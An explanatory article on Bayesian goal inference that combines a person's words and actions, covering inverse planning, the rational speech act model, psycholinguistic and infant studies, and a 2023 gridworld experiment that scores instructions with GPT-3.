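# Bayesian goal inference from what people say and what they do

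## How words and actions can be evidence about one goal

Bayesian goal inference is a method for working out what a person is trying to achieve. An observer considers the goals the person might have and estimates how probable the person's behaviour would be under each. Psychologists use the method to model how people understand one another, and engineers use it in robots and software that help people who have not fully stated what they want. The behaviour can be an action, such as walking towards a door, or something the person says. Some models treat both as evidence about a single goal.

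*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who says "Can you hold that door?" The words alone don't specify which door, but a listener who can see which way the speaker is walking can usually tell that they mean the door ahead, not the one they just passed. The listener still needs the request, because the walking alone wouldn't show that the speaker wanted help.

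Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability behind the method, turns this kind of reasoning into arithmetic. With g for a goal and e for the evidence, it reads:

P(g | e) ∝ P(g) · P(e | g)

The vertical bar means "given". P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the evidence comes in. P(e | g) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if g were the goal. Their product is proportional to P(g | e), the posterior, which is the probability of the goal after the evidence. The observer works out the product for every goal on the list and divides each by the total, so that the posteriors add up to one. When the evidence consists of an utterance u and an action a, the usual form is:

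P(g | u, a) ∝ P(g) · P(u | g) · P(a | g)

This version assumes that words and actions are independent once the goal is fixed. Among people with the same goal, what someone says gives no further information about what they do.

Suppose someone in a kitchen is making either a salad (goal A), a bowl of cereal (goal B) or a sandwich (goal C), and all three are equally likely beforehand. The person says "Could you pass me a bowl?" and then opens the vegetable drawer of the fridge. The likelihoods below are invented but plausible.

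| | A: salad | B: cereal | C: sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of the words | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of the action | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Posterior from the words alone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Posterior from the action alone | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Posterior from both | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the two likelihoods gives 0.24 for the salad, 0.04 for the cereal and 0.03 for the sandwich, so the salad has 77% of the total. Neither clue alone makes the salad more than 50% likely, but the two together do, because the request counts against the sandwich and the drawer counts against the cereal. If both clues had counted against the sandwich and neither against the cereal, the observer would still be unable to tell whether the goal was the salad or the cereal, no matter how many such clues there were.

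*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) describes the same situation for a robot arm that has to carry a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. The user demonstrates a path and says "Stay away". The path might mean that the arm should avoid the laptop or keep close to the person. The words could refer to the laptop, the table or the person. Of these readings, only avoiding the laptop fits both the path and the words.

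The observer can also take in the evidence one piece at a time, using the posterior after the words as the prior for the action. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) studies inference from actions alone, but it suggests this approach as a next step. A robot would use language to set its initial beliefs about a person's broad goal, then watch their actions to infer the particular way they mean to carry it out.

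### Where the likelihood of an action comes from

The likelihoods in the kitchen example were made up, but a working model has to compute them. For actions, the standard approach is inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) set out and tested on people in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Ordinary planning starts from a goal and finds an efficient way to reach it. In inverse planning, the observer starts from the behaviour, works out an efficient plan for each possible goal, and favours the goals whose plans resemble what the person did.

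Sixteen participants watched a dot move through simple mazes, each with three marked goals and a wall in the way. In each of 99 stimuli, the animation paused partway and participants rated how likely each goal was. Some walls were solid and others had a gap. Participants thought the dot was less likely to be heading for the goal in the lower corner when it went around a wall with a gap than when it took the same path around a solid wall, because a dot heading for that corner would have taken the shortcut through the gap.

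To reproduce such judgements, a model needs some tolerance for imperfect behaviour, because real people do not always take the shortest path. The usual device is a noisily rational policy, also called a Boltzmann policy:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β · C(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β · C(s, a′, g))

Here s is the current situation, and C(s, a, g) is the expected cost of reaching the goal if the person takes action a first and then acts sensibly. The sum runs over every action a′ available to the person. In the mazes, the cost was mostly distance, with one unit for a straight step or for standing still and √2 for a diagonal step. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours lower-cost actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the lowest-cost action. Some papers write 1/T in place of β and call T the temperature.

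In the example of the gap in the wall, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on β. Suppose the choice of route is a single action, and the way around costs two units more than the way through the gap for the lower goal but the same for the upper goal. With β = 1, a dot bound for the lower goal goes around with probability 0.12 and a dot bound for the upper goal with probability 0.5, so seeing the dot go around multiplies the odds in favour of the upper goal by about four. With β = 3 the same observation multiplies them by about 200, and with β = 0.1 by only 1.1.

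Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model with their participants' ratings. The version that allowed the dot to change its goal along the way correlated best, at 0.97, while a version with one fixed goal correlated at 0.82. But a crude rule that used only the dot's latest movement reached 0.96, so inverse planning was hardly needed on most trials. The evidence for it comes from a smaller set of trials in which the latest movement was ambiguous. In those trials, people who had seen the dot go around the gap rated the upper goal nearly twice as likely as the lower one, while under the crude rule the two were about equally likely. People evidently kept the whole path in mind, at least in small mazes with the possible goals marked. The fixed-goal version's weaker fit also suggests a problem with the joint formula above, which has a single g. If the person changes their mind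 between speaking and acting, the two clues are about different goals.

An observer can't measure β directly, and overestimating it does more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people with different amounts of noise in small grid worlds made of square cells and had a program infer their preferences. Assuming too high a β made the program overconfident, because it treated mistakes as deliberate choices. They also proved that when a person chooses badly, the likelihood of that choice under their true preferences shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Assuming too low a β did much less harm, so they advise erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available. Where a short calibration is possible, the observer can give the person a known objective, watch how they pursue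 it, and fit β to that behavior.

The policy has a deeper problem that no value of β fixes. It assumes that people know how good each option is and sometimes pick a worse one, but people also make mistakes because they haven't planned far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that uses its first key to get closer to a gem, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys. An observer who assumes good planning with occasional slips may conclude that the agent never wanted that gem. The paper instead models the agent as a planner that searches up to a fixed limit, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. With this model, the observer can recognise a goal even from a failed attempt.

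### Where the likelihood of an utterance comes from

Speaking is also a purposeful action, and the rational speech act model treats it as one. A listener in this model considers both what the sentence means and why the speaker chose it over other things they could have said.

*Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) gives an example with three faces. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. A speaker who can mention either a hat or glasses says "my friend has glasses". Taken literally, this fits two of the faces equally well. But most people pick the face with only glasses, because if the friend had a hat, mentioning it would have singled out one face.

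The model builds this up in three steps. It starts from an imaginary literal listener, who rules out whatever makes the sentence false and otherwise keeps to the prior. Next comes a speaker who wants that listener to end up with the right idea, and who picks utterance u to convey meaning w with probability

P(u | w) ∝ exp(α · log P_lit(w | u))

where P_lit(w | u) is the literal listener's confidence in w after hearing u. The parameter α does the same job as β does for actions. Last comes the real listener, who applies Bayes' rule to that speaker. With α = 1 and equal priors, a speaker whose friend has both hat and glasses says "hat" two times in three and "glasses" the rest of the time, while a speaker whose friend has only glasses always says "glasses". The listener who hears "glasses" therefore gives the glasses-only face a probability of 0.75. With α = 2 it rises to 0.83.

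The first experimental test was on a similar scale. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, showed people small sets of coloured shapes and asked them to bet on which one a speaker meant by a single word such as "blue". They measured the prior separately, by telling another group that the speaker had used a word they did not know and asking them to guess the object. Those guesses alone correlated only weakly with the listeners' bets (0.19). Combined with the model's likelihoods, they correlated at 0.99, or 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100. This strongly supports combining prior and likelihood, though only in games with a handful of objects and very few words.

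This evidence also supports a theory of listeners more than a theory of speakers. Goodman and Frank note that the model captures what listeners assume, "perhaps optimistic[ally]", about how rationally people speak. Speakers in such games often say more than they need to, for example "glasses and no hat". An assistant that treats every word as a carefully weighed choice could read too much into a sentence somebody blurted out.

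The hidden variable in these games is the object the speaker means, rather than a goal. To compute P(u | g), a model also needs an account of what a person with goal g would want to tell someone. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) model a speaker who forms a plan for the goal and puts into words the parts that the helper should carry out. A language model supplies the probability of the exact wording. They combine this with inverse planning, which fits naturally because both methods work back from a rational person's choices to the state of mind behind them.

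### Words and actions as the same kind of choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring the two under one formula. Their setting is a robot that tries to learn a person's reward function, a score for each course of events that stands for how much the person wants it. A goal is a simple case, with a reward for reaching the end state and none for missing it. They propose that a robot can interpret many kinds of human feedback as a noisily rational choice from a set of options:

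P(c | r) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

Here c is the option the person chose and r is the reward function. The grounding function ψ translates each option into something the robot would do, because a sentence or a button press has no reward of its own.

For example, a person who presses a robot's off button makes it stay where it is instead of finishing its path. From this, the robot learns that the person preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do. The set of options is "implicit" because nobody laid it out for the person. If the robot is wrong about what the alternatives were, it draws the wrong conclusion about what the person wants.

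For language, the options are the instructions the person might have given, and ψ maps each one to the courses of action consistent with it. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so, and the robot can infer this because the formula compares the instruction with the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues show that for language their formula is equivalent to the rational speech act model. For demonstrations, the options are all the paths the person could have taken, and the formula is again the noisily rational policy, applied to whole paths.

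Signals can then be combined by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind of signal. A person may find it easy to say which of two paths they prefer but hard to steer a robot arm along either, so using one β for both would give clumsy steering too much weight. Ghosal and colleagues recommend fitting β separately for each type of feedback for this reason. In the joint formula, the β values also determine how much weight words and actions each get when they disagree.

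### When words and actions are not independent

Multiplying the two likelihoods is still correct only if the words and the action are independent given the goal, and sometimes they aren't. If someone takes a tomato from the fridge and says "I'm just getting a tomato," the words describe the action and add almost nothing about the goal. An observer who multiplies the likelihoods counts the same evidence twice and becomes too confident that the person is making a salad.

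Multiplying the two probabilities can also give too low a result. Suppose a person wants to reach a garden and is equally likely to plan a route through a blue door or a red one. On the blue plan, they ask for the blue key with probability 0.8 and head for the blue door with probability 0.9. On the red plan, they never ask for the blue key, and they wander towards the blue door with probability 0.1. Given only the goal, the request has probability 0.4 and the movement 0.5. Their product is 0.2, but the true probability of seeing both is 0.36, because the request and the movement tend to come from the same plan. Ying and colleagues deal with this by generating the words and the movements from one plan and giving each goal exactly one plan, so fixing the goal also fixes the plan. This keeps the arithmetic exact but ignores that people can reach the same goal in different ways.

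Jeon and colleagues point to another dependence. A person who can speak, push the robot or switch it off also chooses which of these to do, and that choice is evidence about the goal. For example, someone who reaches for the off switch has decided that a correction would not be enough. Multiplying the separate likelihoods leaves this evidence out, so they add the choice, which they call the meta-choice, to the model as another noisily rational choice, made among kinds of feedback.

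The exact rule, which needs no independence assumption, is P(u, a | g) = P(a | g) · P(u | a, g). The likelihood of the words depends on the action as well as on the goal. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) start from this form in *QuickLAP*. Their user nudges the steering wheel of a semi-autonomous car while saying something, perhaps only "Stay away!" If the nudge moved the car away from both a puddle and a traffic cone, the user could mean either. The researchers consider it infeasible to write down how people's free-form speech depends on their preferences and movements, so they give a language model the utterance and a description of what the nudge changed. The model estimates how the user's preferences differ from the car's current settings and rates its confidence in that estimate. "Stay away!" gets only moderate confidence, so it changes the settings less than "Stay away from cones",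 which gets high confidence. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this method cut the error in the inferred preferences by more than 70% compared with learning from the physical corrections alone or combining the two signals by rules of thumb.

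## How people use a speaker's actions to understand a request

Most laboratory studies of how people combine words and actions use requests that could apply to either of two objects. Before helping, a listener has to identify the object the speaker means, which linguists call the referent. The speaker's actions are often the best clue.

### A cook with her hands full

In 2004, Hanna and Tanenhaus tested this with a cooking task, which Faust (2014) describes second-hand in a set of seminar slides, *Pragmatic effects on reference resolution in a collaborative task*. A research assistant played a cook who read a recipe aloud, and each of twelve participants acted as her helper. The two shared a table, with some kitchen objects in the cook's area and others in the helper's. The researchers told the helpers that the cook couldn't reach the helper's objects, and that they should move things from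 her area only when she was busy. An eye tracker recorded where each helper looked, and the cook wore sunglasses to hide where she was looking.

At the key moment, the cook made a request such as "could you put the cake mix next to the mixing bowl?" The only cake mix was in the helper's area on some trials, while on others there was a second one in the cook's area and the request had no adjective to tell them apart. The cook either had finished her previous step, such as putting paper liners in a cupcake tin, or still had her hands full.

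A cook with free hands can pick up the box beside her herself, so if she asks for cake mix, she probably means the helper's box. If her hands are full, she could mean either. Helpers' eye movements followed this reasoning. When there were two boxes and the cook's hands were full, helpers widened their search to include her side of the table while she was still naming the object.

To illustrate the inference with invented numbers, suppose the cook is equally likely to want either box. If she wants the helper's, she asks 90% of the time, whether or not her hands are full. If she wants her own, she asks 90% of the time when her hands are full but only 5% of the time when they are free. When she asks, the probability that she means her own box is therefore 50% if her hands are full and about 5% if they are free.

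Before she speaks, her full hands are no evidence of which box she wants, because they are equally likely to be full whichever it is. They matter only because they change the probability of her request, the term P(u | a, g) in the exact rule for combining words and actions. A model that multiplied separate likelihoods for the words and the action would miss this effect. If her hands are full half the time, that model would give her own box a probability of 0.35 whether or not they are full.

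The experiment gave the helpers a good deal of assistance with this inference. They heard the rule at the start, and in some practice-like trials the cook began to ask for something, then corrected herself, saying "Actually I can put the large pie tin on the cutting board". The experiment therefore shows how fast people can apply such a rule, not whether they would come up with it themselves. Faust also notes that the wording of the request differed: a cook with free hands said "And could you", while a busy one said "Oh, and first could you". The helper could have inferred from this wording that the cook was in the middle of something, even without looking at her hands.

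### Where the speaker is looking

A speaker's gaze is an even earlier clue to what they mean than their hands are. According to *Eye’ll Help You Out! How the Gaze Cue Reduces the Cognitive Load*, speakers look at an object 800 to 1,000 milliseconds before they refer to it, and listeners look at it 200 to 300 milliseconds after the speaker starts to name it. A listener who follows the speaker's eyes could therefore find the object before hearing its name.

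Hanna and Brennan (2007), in *Speakers' eye gaze disambiguates referring expressions early during face-to-face conversation*, tested whether listeners use a speaker's gaze to work out which object the speaker means. Pairs of students sat on either side of a low barrier. They could see each other's faces but not each other's shelves, which held identical sets of coloured shapes. One student, the director, told the other, the matcher, which shape to move. The target might be a blue circle with five dots, and another blue circle with six dots would be either next to it or several places away. The description fitted both circles from the word "blue" until the director reached the number of dots, about 1.7 seconds later on average.

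When the shelves mirrored each other and the similar circles were far apart, matchers spent 33% of the first half-second after the colour word looking at the target. They looked at it about as much when there was only one blue shape (30%), but less when the two circles were side by side (22.5%) and the director's gaze could hardly help matchers tell them apart. The early preference for the target then faded for about a second. Hanna and Brennan suggest that matchers looked back and forth between the two circles while the director counted dots.

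Some of this could be a simple reflex, because people tend to look where others look. In a second experiment with 12 pairs, the researchers replaced the dots with letters and, in half of the trials, reversed the order of the shapes on the director's side, so that a glance to one side meant the target was on the other. Matchers knew about the reversal. Their looks towards the correct side still began to rise before the director named a colour, but about half a second later than with mirrored shelves. They seem to have followed the glance first and then corrected for the layout. There is weaker evidence that this correction told them which shape the director meant. In the last half-second window the researchers analysed, matchers with reversed shelves reliably preferred the target to its rival only when the two were side by side, where gaze should help least.

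In the 2007 experiments, the director's head usually turned with the eyes, so the effects of the two couldn't be separated. Hanna, Brennan and Savietta (2019), in *Eye Gaze and Head Orientation Cues in Face-to-Face Referential Communication*, separated them by putting mirrored sunglasses on some directors. Head orientation alone quickly drew matchers' attention to the correct side, and seeing the eyes as well let them identify the target earlier. This finding is also relevant to the cooking experiment, because the cook's sunglasses hid her eyes but not the direction of her head.

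### How early people take the speaker into account

Hanna and Tanenhaus designed the cooking task partly as an answer to Keysar and colleagues' 2000 paper, *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, which tracked people's eyes as they followed a speaker's instructions to move objects. Listeners considered even objects that the speaker couldn't see and so could not have meant. Keysar and colleagues concluded that people first interpret words from their own point of view and then use what they know about the speaker to correct mistakes. Hanna and Tanenhaus objected that the setup made self-centred errors likely because it forced listeners to ignore very noticeable objects.

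Brown-Schmidt and Hanna (2011), in *Talking in another person's shoes*, argue that listeners combine the speaker's perspective with other probabilistic constraints as they interpret what the speaker says. This account is the closest to a Bayesian model, in which listeners can use any source of evidence without first processing another. However, Barr et al. (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, say that a recent version of this view, in which listeners weigh their own and the speaker's perspective at the same time, seems incompatible with some findings.

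This dispute makes little difference to a model of goal inference, because Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the words or the situation come first, and both sides accept that listeners end up using both. It matters more if the model is meant to describe a listener's thinking from moment to moment.

### Infants who know the game

In the cooking and gaze experiments, the listener had to work out which object the speaker meant. Sometimes the object is obvious and the listener has to work out what the speaker wants done with it, which is closer to inferring a goal. Liebal, Behne and colleagues (2009) studied this in children who were only beginning to talk, in *Infants use shared experience to interpret pointing gestures*.

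Each infant first worked on a puzzle with one adult, who couldn't find the last piece and left the room. The infant then played at tidying objects into a basket with another adult. When the first adult came back, one of the two pointed to an orange triangle on the floor and said "Oh, there!" The triangle could have been the missing puzzle piece or one more thing to tidy up. Most 18-month-olds put it in the puzzle if their puzzle partner pointed, and in the basket if their tidying partner did. The 14-month-olds showed no such difference.

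The researchers suspected that two games and two adults were too much for the younger infants to remember, so they ran a second study with only the tidying game. Either the infant's tidying partner or another familiar adult pointed at a new object. Of the 30 infants aged 14 months, 11 tidied it away when their partner pointed and 5 when the other adult did. Among 30 infants aged 18 months, the numbers were 14 and 8. No infant tidied only for the adult who hadn't played. More than half in each age group tidied for neither adult, so the effect comes from the six infants at each age who tidied only for their partner.

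Onishi, Krehm and Vouloumanos (2014) list a simpler explanation for results like these, that infants associate particular people with particular actions. Seeing the tidying partner point might just remind an infant of tidying. Liebal and colleagues reply that both adults were in the room whenever one of them pointed. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the infant was presumably paying most attention to the one who was pointing. Their better reply cites an earlier study by Moll and colleagues in which 14-month-olds heard an ambiguous request. The infants chose an object they had explored together with the adult, but not one they had only watched the adult explore alone, even though an association should have formed in both cases.

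### When new words override old choices

Infants also use words to decide how far to rely on a person's past behaviour. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* (Song, Baillargeon and Fisher, 2014) describes an earlier experiment by Martin, Onishi and Vouloumanos in which 12-month-olds watched a woman repeatedly choose one of two objects. When she could no longer reach them, she said "Koba!" to someone who could. The infants looked longer if that person offered her the object she had not chosen. Longer looking usually means that an infant did not expect what happened, so they had apparently used her past choices to work out what an unfamiliar word meant.

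Song and colleagues then asked what infants expect when the word changes. In their first experiment, 46 infants aged 12 months saw a woman reach four times for a toy egg rather than a toy tree. Some heard a recorded voice say "A dax!" before each reach, and others heard nothing. The toys then swapped places and the woman reached for one of them again, after the same word, a new word ("A pilk!") or no word.

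| What the infants heard | Seconds looking when she took the tree | Seconds looking when she took the egg |
|---|---|---|
| No words | 29.6 | 13.0 |
| "A dax!" throughout | 20.8 | 13.1 |
| "A dax!", then "A pilk!" | 11.4 | 14.2 |

When she said nothing or kept using the same word, the infants expected her to take the egg again. When she used a new word, they looked about equally long at either choice. They did not infer, as an adult probably would, that "a pilk" was the tree. In Bayesian terms, the new word made them less confident that she would take the egg but did not lead them to favor the tree.

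Equal looking could also mean that the new word had overwhelmed the infants. To check, the researchers played the same word to two more groups, before or after a reach for the tree, but changed what the infants had heard earlier. One group had heard two different words alternate while the woman kept choosing the egg, so they could not use the words to predict her choices. The other had always heard the word after she had picked up the toy, too late to predict what she would do. Both groups looked at the tree event for about 25 seconds, roughly twice as long as infants who had always heard a single word before the reach. They could evidently cope with the new word, and they disregarded it as a clue when it had not been useful before. Each group had only eight infants, but the difference was large. At 7 months, infants ignored the change of word and went on expecting the egg.

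### Deliberate signals and accidental movements

The reasoning in the rational speech act model should also apply to a glance or a pointing finger, as long as the person chose it to communicate. Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, tested this in six online experiments with 231 adults.

Participants saw a cartoon animal standing between two tables. One table held an unfamiliar object, A. The other held another A and a different object, B. The animal turned to the table with two objects and asked for, say, a "dax". It probably wanted B, because if it had wanted A, it could have made this clear by turning to the table where A was the only object.

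In the first experiment, participants chose B 80% of the time when the animal looked at the table and spoke, and 79% when it also pointed. Without speech, they chose B 81% of the time after a look alone and 77% after a look and a point. A second experiment, in which each person saw only one kind of signal, gave almost the same results, so participants had not just carried over an answer from the spoken version. Even in the silent versions, though, a written line on the screen always told participants to give the animal the toy it wanted, so they didn't have to work out that it was making a request.

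A third experiment varied what the animal knew. Participants chose B 67% of the time in the ordinary version, but about half the time when a barrier hid the table with the single A from the animal (51%) or when that object appeared only after the request (45%). In both cases, the animal didn't know about the single A when it made the request, so it couldn't have rejected it.

The last three experiments gave the animal some other reason to face the table with two objects. When it turned because another animal said "hi", participants still chose B 64% of the time, compared with 75% after a deliberate turn. When it turned towards a ringing bell, the figures were 59% and 74%. Neither difference was statistically reliable. The inference clearly disappeared only when a tornado picked the animal up and set it down facing the table, with 53% choosing B compared with 80% after a deliberate turn. People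 do seem to discount a movement that the speaker didn't choose, but the evidence is much less clear when the speaker turns on purpose for an unrelated reason, which a robot watching people at home would see all the time.

The choice between the tables has the same structure as the example of the friend with glasses, so with α between 1 and 2 the model again predicts 75% to 83%, this time for B. In the first experiment, 77% to 81% of choices were B, which is within that range. But the percentage of choices doesn't measure how confident each person was. If everyone had thought B was 80% likely and picked the likelier object, all of them would have chosen B. The observed 80% could instead arise if 60% of people were certain of B and the rest guessed at random.

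Eye movements have a similar limitation. In Hanna and Brennan's second experiment, directors first looked towards the target's side of the shelves 97% of the time, yet with mirrored shelves only 63% of matchers' first looks went to that side. The matchers may still have thought the director's gaze was reliable, since people look at things for many reasons. To test whether people weigh words and actions as Bayes' rule prescribes, researchers need to ask them how likely they think each goal is, as Ying and colleagues did in 2023.

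## The 2023 experiment on judging a team's goal from instructions and movements

Ying and colleagues tested whether a Bayesian model that combines words and actions reaches the same conclusions as people. They made short animations of a person and a robot working together, asked participants at several points what the pair was trying to get, and ran the model on the same animations. Both the participants and the model judged the team as outside observers.

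### Doors, keys and gems

The animations show a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, set in a small maze of square cells (a gridworld). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a one-player version in their 2020 work on planners with limited foresight, and Ying and colleagues added a second player. One player is a human principal who wants one of four coloured gems. The other is a robot assistant, which can fetch keys and unlock doors but can't pick up gems. A key opens only doors of its own colour and disappears after one use. Players on neighbouring cells can hand things to each other. They take turns, and a player with nothing useful to do can wait, which carries 60% of the penalty of any other action.

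Under these rules, a request for help can immediately make some gems less likely to be the goal. A principal who can walk directly to the green gem doesn't need the robot, so a request to unlock a door suggests a different goal. But if two gems lie behind that door, the request fits both, and the observer has to watch where the principal goes next.

### One mind for two players

A full model of the pair would be complicated. The robot doesn't know at the start which gem the principal wants, so the observer would have to track the robot's changing beliefs about the goal. The principal would choose words based on what the robot was likely to conclude from them, the robot might allow for that when interpreting them, and this reasoning about each other could continue through further levels.

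Ying and colleagues avoid this by treating the pair as a single group agent, with one goal g and one joint plan π that covers both players' moves. The posterior is then

P(g | u, a) ∝ P(g) · P(u | π_g) · ∏ P(a_human | π_g) · P(a_robot | π_g)

where π_g is the plan for goal g and the product runs over all the moves so far. The four gems start with equal priors, and the program updates their probabilities after the instruction and again after each move.

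The likelihood of a move comes from a noisily rational policy that evaluates moves using the optimal joint plans. Finding these plans for every possible arrangement of players, keys and doors would take too long, so the program searches only from situations that occur in the animation and reuses the results of earlier searches.

Ying and colleagues point out a problem with the group agent, which is that if both players already share the plan, neither should need to announce it. They reply partly that an observer can get by with a rough model of the team, and this one takes far less computation than the full version. They also appeal to a theory of cooperation called the Imagined We. According to *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021), the shared mind exists only in each partner's imagination. Their versions can differ, and communication brings them into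 line. On this view, the principal speaks because the robot does not yet know what "we" want.

That explains the announcement, but it doesn't fit well with a formula that treats the robot's moves as evidence from the start. If the robot knows only that the principal wants the blue door open, it will fetch the blue key whichever gem the principal is after, so the fetching gives no evidence about the gem beyond the request itself. The model still counts it as further evidence against any gem whose plan doesn't use the blue key. This problem doesn't show up in the animations, because the researchers built both players' moves around one known gem. A robot that has to infer the goal can't count its own moves in this way, and the same researchers changed this part of the model when they turned it into the CLIPS assistant.

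### How the model scores an instruction

To find the likelihood of an instruction, the program computes the most efficient plan for each gem. It then removes steps through the maze and keeps only the salient actions, those worth mentioning to the robot, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door. The model sets the probability that the principal speaks at 0.95 if any salient actions remain and at 0.05 if none do.

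The last step is to estimate how likely the principal would be to put those actions into these exact words. For this, the researchers used Curie, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Its prompt contained seven examples that paired salient actions in a formal notation with an English sentence. One example paired the notation for the robot handing over a blue key with "Hand me the blue key." The salient actions for the gem in question followed the examples. Curie didn't have to write anything. The program only needed the probability that Curie assigned to the sentence the principal had actually used, which is a product over its words:

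P(u | α) = P(w₁ | α) · P(w₂ | w₁, α) · … · P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, α)

Here α stands for the salient actions together with the examples, and w₁ to wₙ are the sentence's tokens, which can be words or parts of words. In *GenGPT3.jl*, the probcomp research group's library for using GPT-3 in this way, the text must also end with a stop marker, so the score is for the complete sentence.

Suppose the principal says "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The robot unlocks a blue door in the plans for the yellow and blue gems and a red door in the plan for the red gem, while the green gem requires no help. Most of the words are about equally likely for either door, but "blue" might have a probability of 0.9 given the blue-door plan and 0.045 given the red-door plan (all the numbers here are invented). If the whole sentence has a probability of 0.002 for a blue door, it then has 0.0001 for a red one. Suppose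 it has 0.0005 for the green gem, whose plan has no salient actions. After multiplying by the probability of speaking at all, the yellow and blue gems get 48% each, the red gem 2% and the green gem less than 1%. The sentence probabilities are small because a request can be phrased in so many ways, but only the ratios between the gems affect the result.

### Why the researchers used a base model

Curie is a base model, meaning it was trained to continue text but not further trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Ying and colleagues chose it because its probabilities for utterances seemed reasonably well calibrated and they didn't need the better writing of larger models. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explained more fully that base models spread their probability more widely, while models tuned on instructions or human preferences can be overconfident and favour a narrow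 range of outputs.

This matters because a likelihood has to work for whatever wording a person uses. If a tuned model assigns nearly all its probability to one polite way of asking for a key, a blunter request gets almost none under any goal. The ratios between those tiny probabilities may then reflect style more than meaning.

Later research on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, mostly supports using a base model to score requests. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one language model. The base version and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than a third version further trained on preferences, which was significantly miscalibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes some of the loss of calibration to instruction tuning as well. Both papers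 are about confidence in answers, though, so their support is indirect.

A tuned model can also have advantages. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used one for a comparison program that had to choose among a larger set of possible commands, because it put more probability on the sensible ones. Curie is no longer available.

### What the participants saw

Ying and colleagues built six mazes and made two to four animations in each, 20 in total. They produced the moves partly with an automated planner and partly by hand, to make the goals more varied and ambiguous. For each animation they wrote one instruction, which the principal gave at the start. Some were requests and others were commands, such as "Pass me the blue key."

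The researchers recruited 120 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Half saw the animations with the instructions and half saw them without. Each participant watched 10 of the 20 animations, which paused at four or five judgment points, including one before anyone had moved. About 30 people judged each animation. The researchers paid a bonus for accurate, well-calibrated answers and excluded one participant with a very low score.

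At each pause, participants ticked every gem they thought was a likely goal, or chose "All Equally Likely", instead of giving percentages. The researchers then divided the probability evenly among the ticked gems. Someone who thought blue was slightly more likely than yellow had to tick either blue alone or both. Finer differences in probability appear only in the averages, where 0.75 for the blue gem could mean that half the group ticked blue alone and half ticked blue and yellow.

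### How much the instructions helped

The model's probabilities correlated with the participants' average answers at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. Ying and colleagues suspect the fit was better with instructions because participants agreed with each other more. The standard deviation between participants was 0.150 with instructions and 0.188 without.

The table gives the average probability of the true gem at the first, middle and last judgment points.

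| | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without instructions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without instructions | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

People who had read the instruction were more confident in the true gem before anyone moved (0.51) than people who hadn't read it were halfway through (0.44). The instruction usually narrowed the choice to one or two gems, and the early moves added little. Later moves settled which gem it was, and by the end having read the instruction made almost no difference.

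In one animation, for example, the principal could walk straight to the green gem, while the other three gems and the robot were in an area closed off by a red door and a blue door. The red gem was nearer the red door, and the yellow and blue gems were nearer the blue one. The principal asked the robot to unlock the blue door. Participants who saw the request immediately favoured yellow and blue over red and green, as the model did. Those who hadn't seen it began with roughly equal probabilities for all four gems, and favoured yellow and blue only when the robot unlocked the door, at step 30 of 39.

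### Where people and the model differed

The model gave the true gem a higher probability than people did at every stage. Some of this difference may come from averaging, because a few careless answers can keep a group's average away from 0 and 1. The animation with the blue door suggests another reason. By step 20 the robot had picked up the blue key, and the model without instructions gave the green gem almost no probability. A team that wanted the green gem had no use for the key, and the robot could have saved effort by waiting. Participants without instructions still considered green possible. They may have allowed for a robot that fetched a key without knowing the goal, which the group-agent model rules out.

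The model's extra confidence didn't make it less accurate. Ying and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between the probabilities and the truth, so lower scores are better. With instructions, the model scored 0.09 at the first judgment point and people scored 0.10. A guess that divided the probability equally among the four gems would score 0.19.

### What the close fit can show

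Much of the model's 0.965 correlation with people's answers is easy to achieve. By the last judgment point, almost any sensible method would give one gem a probability near 1 and the rest near 0, which raises the correlation. Even the version of the model that ignored the instructions correlated at 0.87 with people who had read them. Squaring the correlations shows the improvement more clearly, since the variation in people's answers that the model failed to account for fell from 24% to 7% when it used the instructions.

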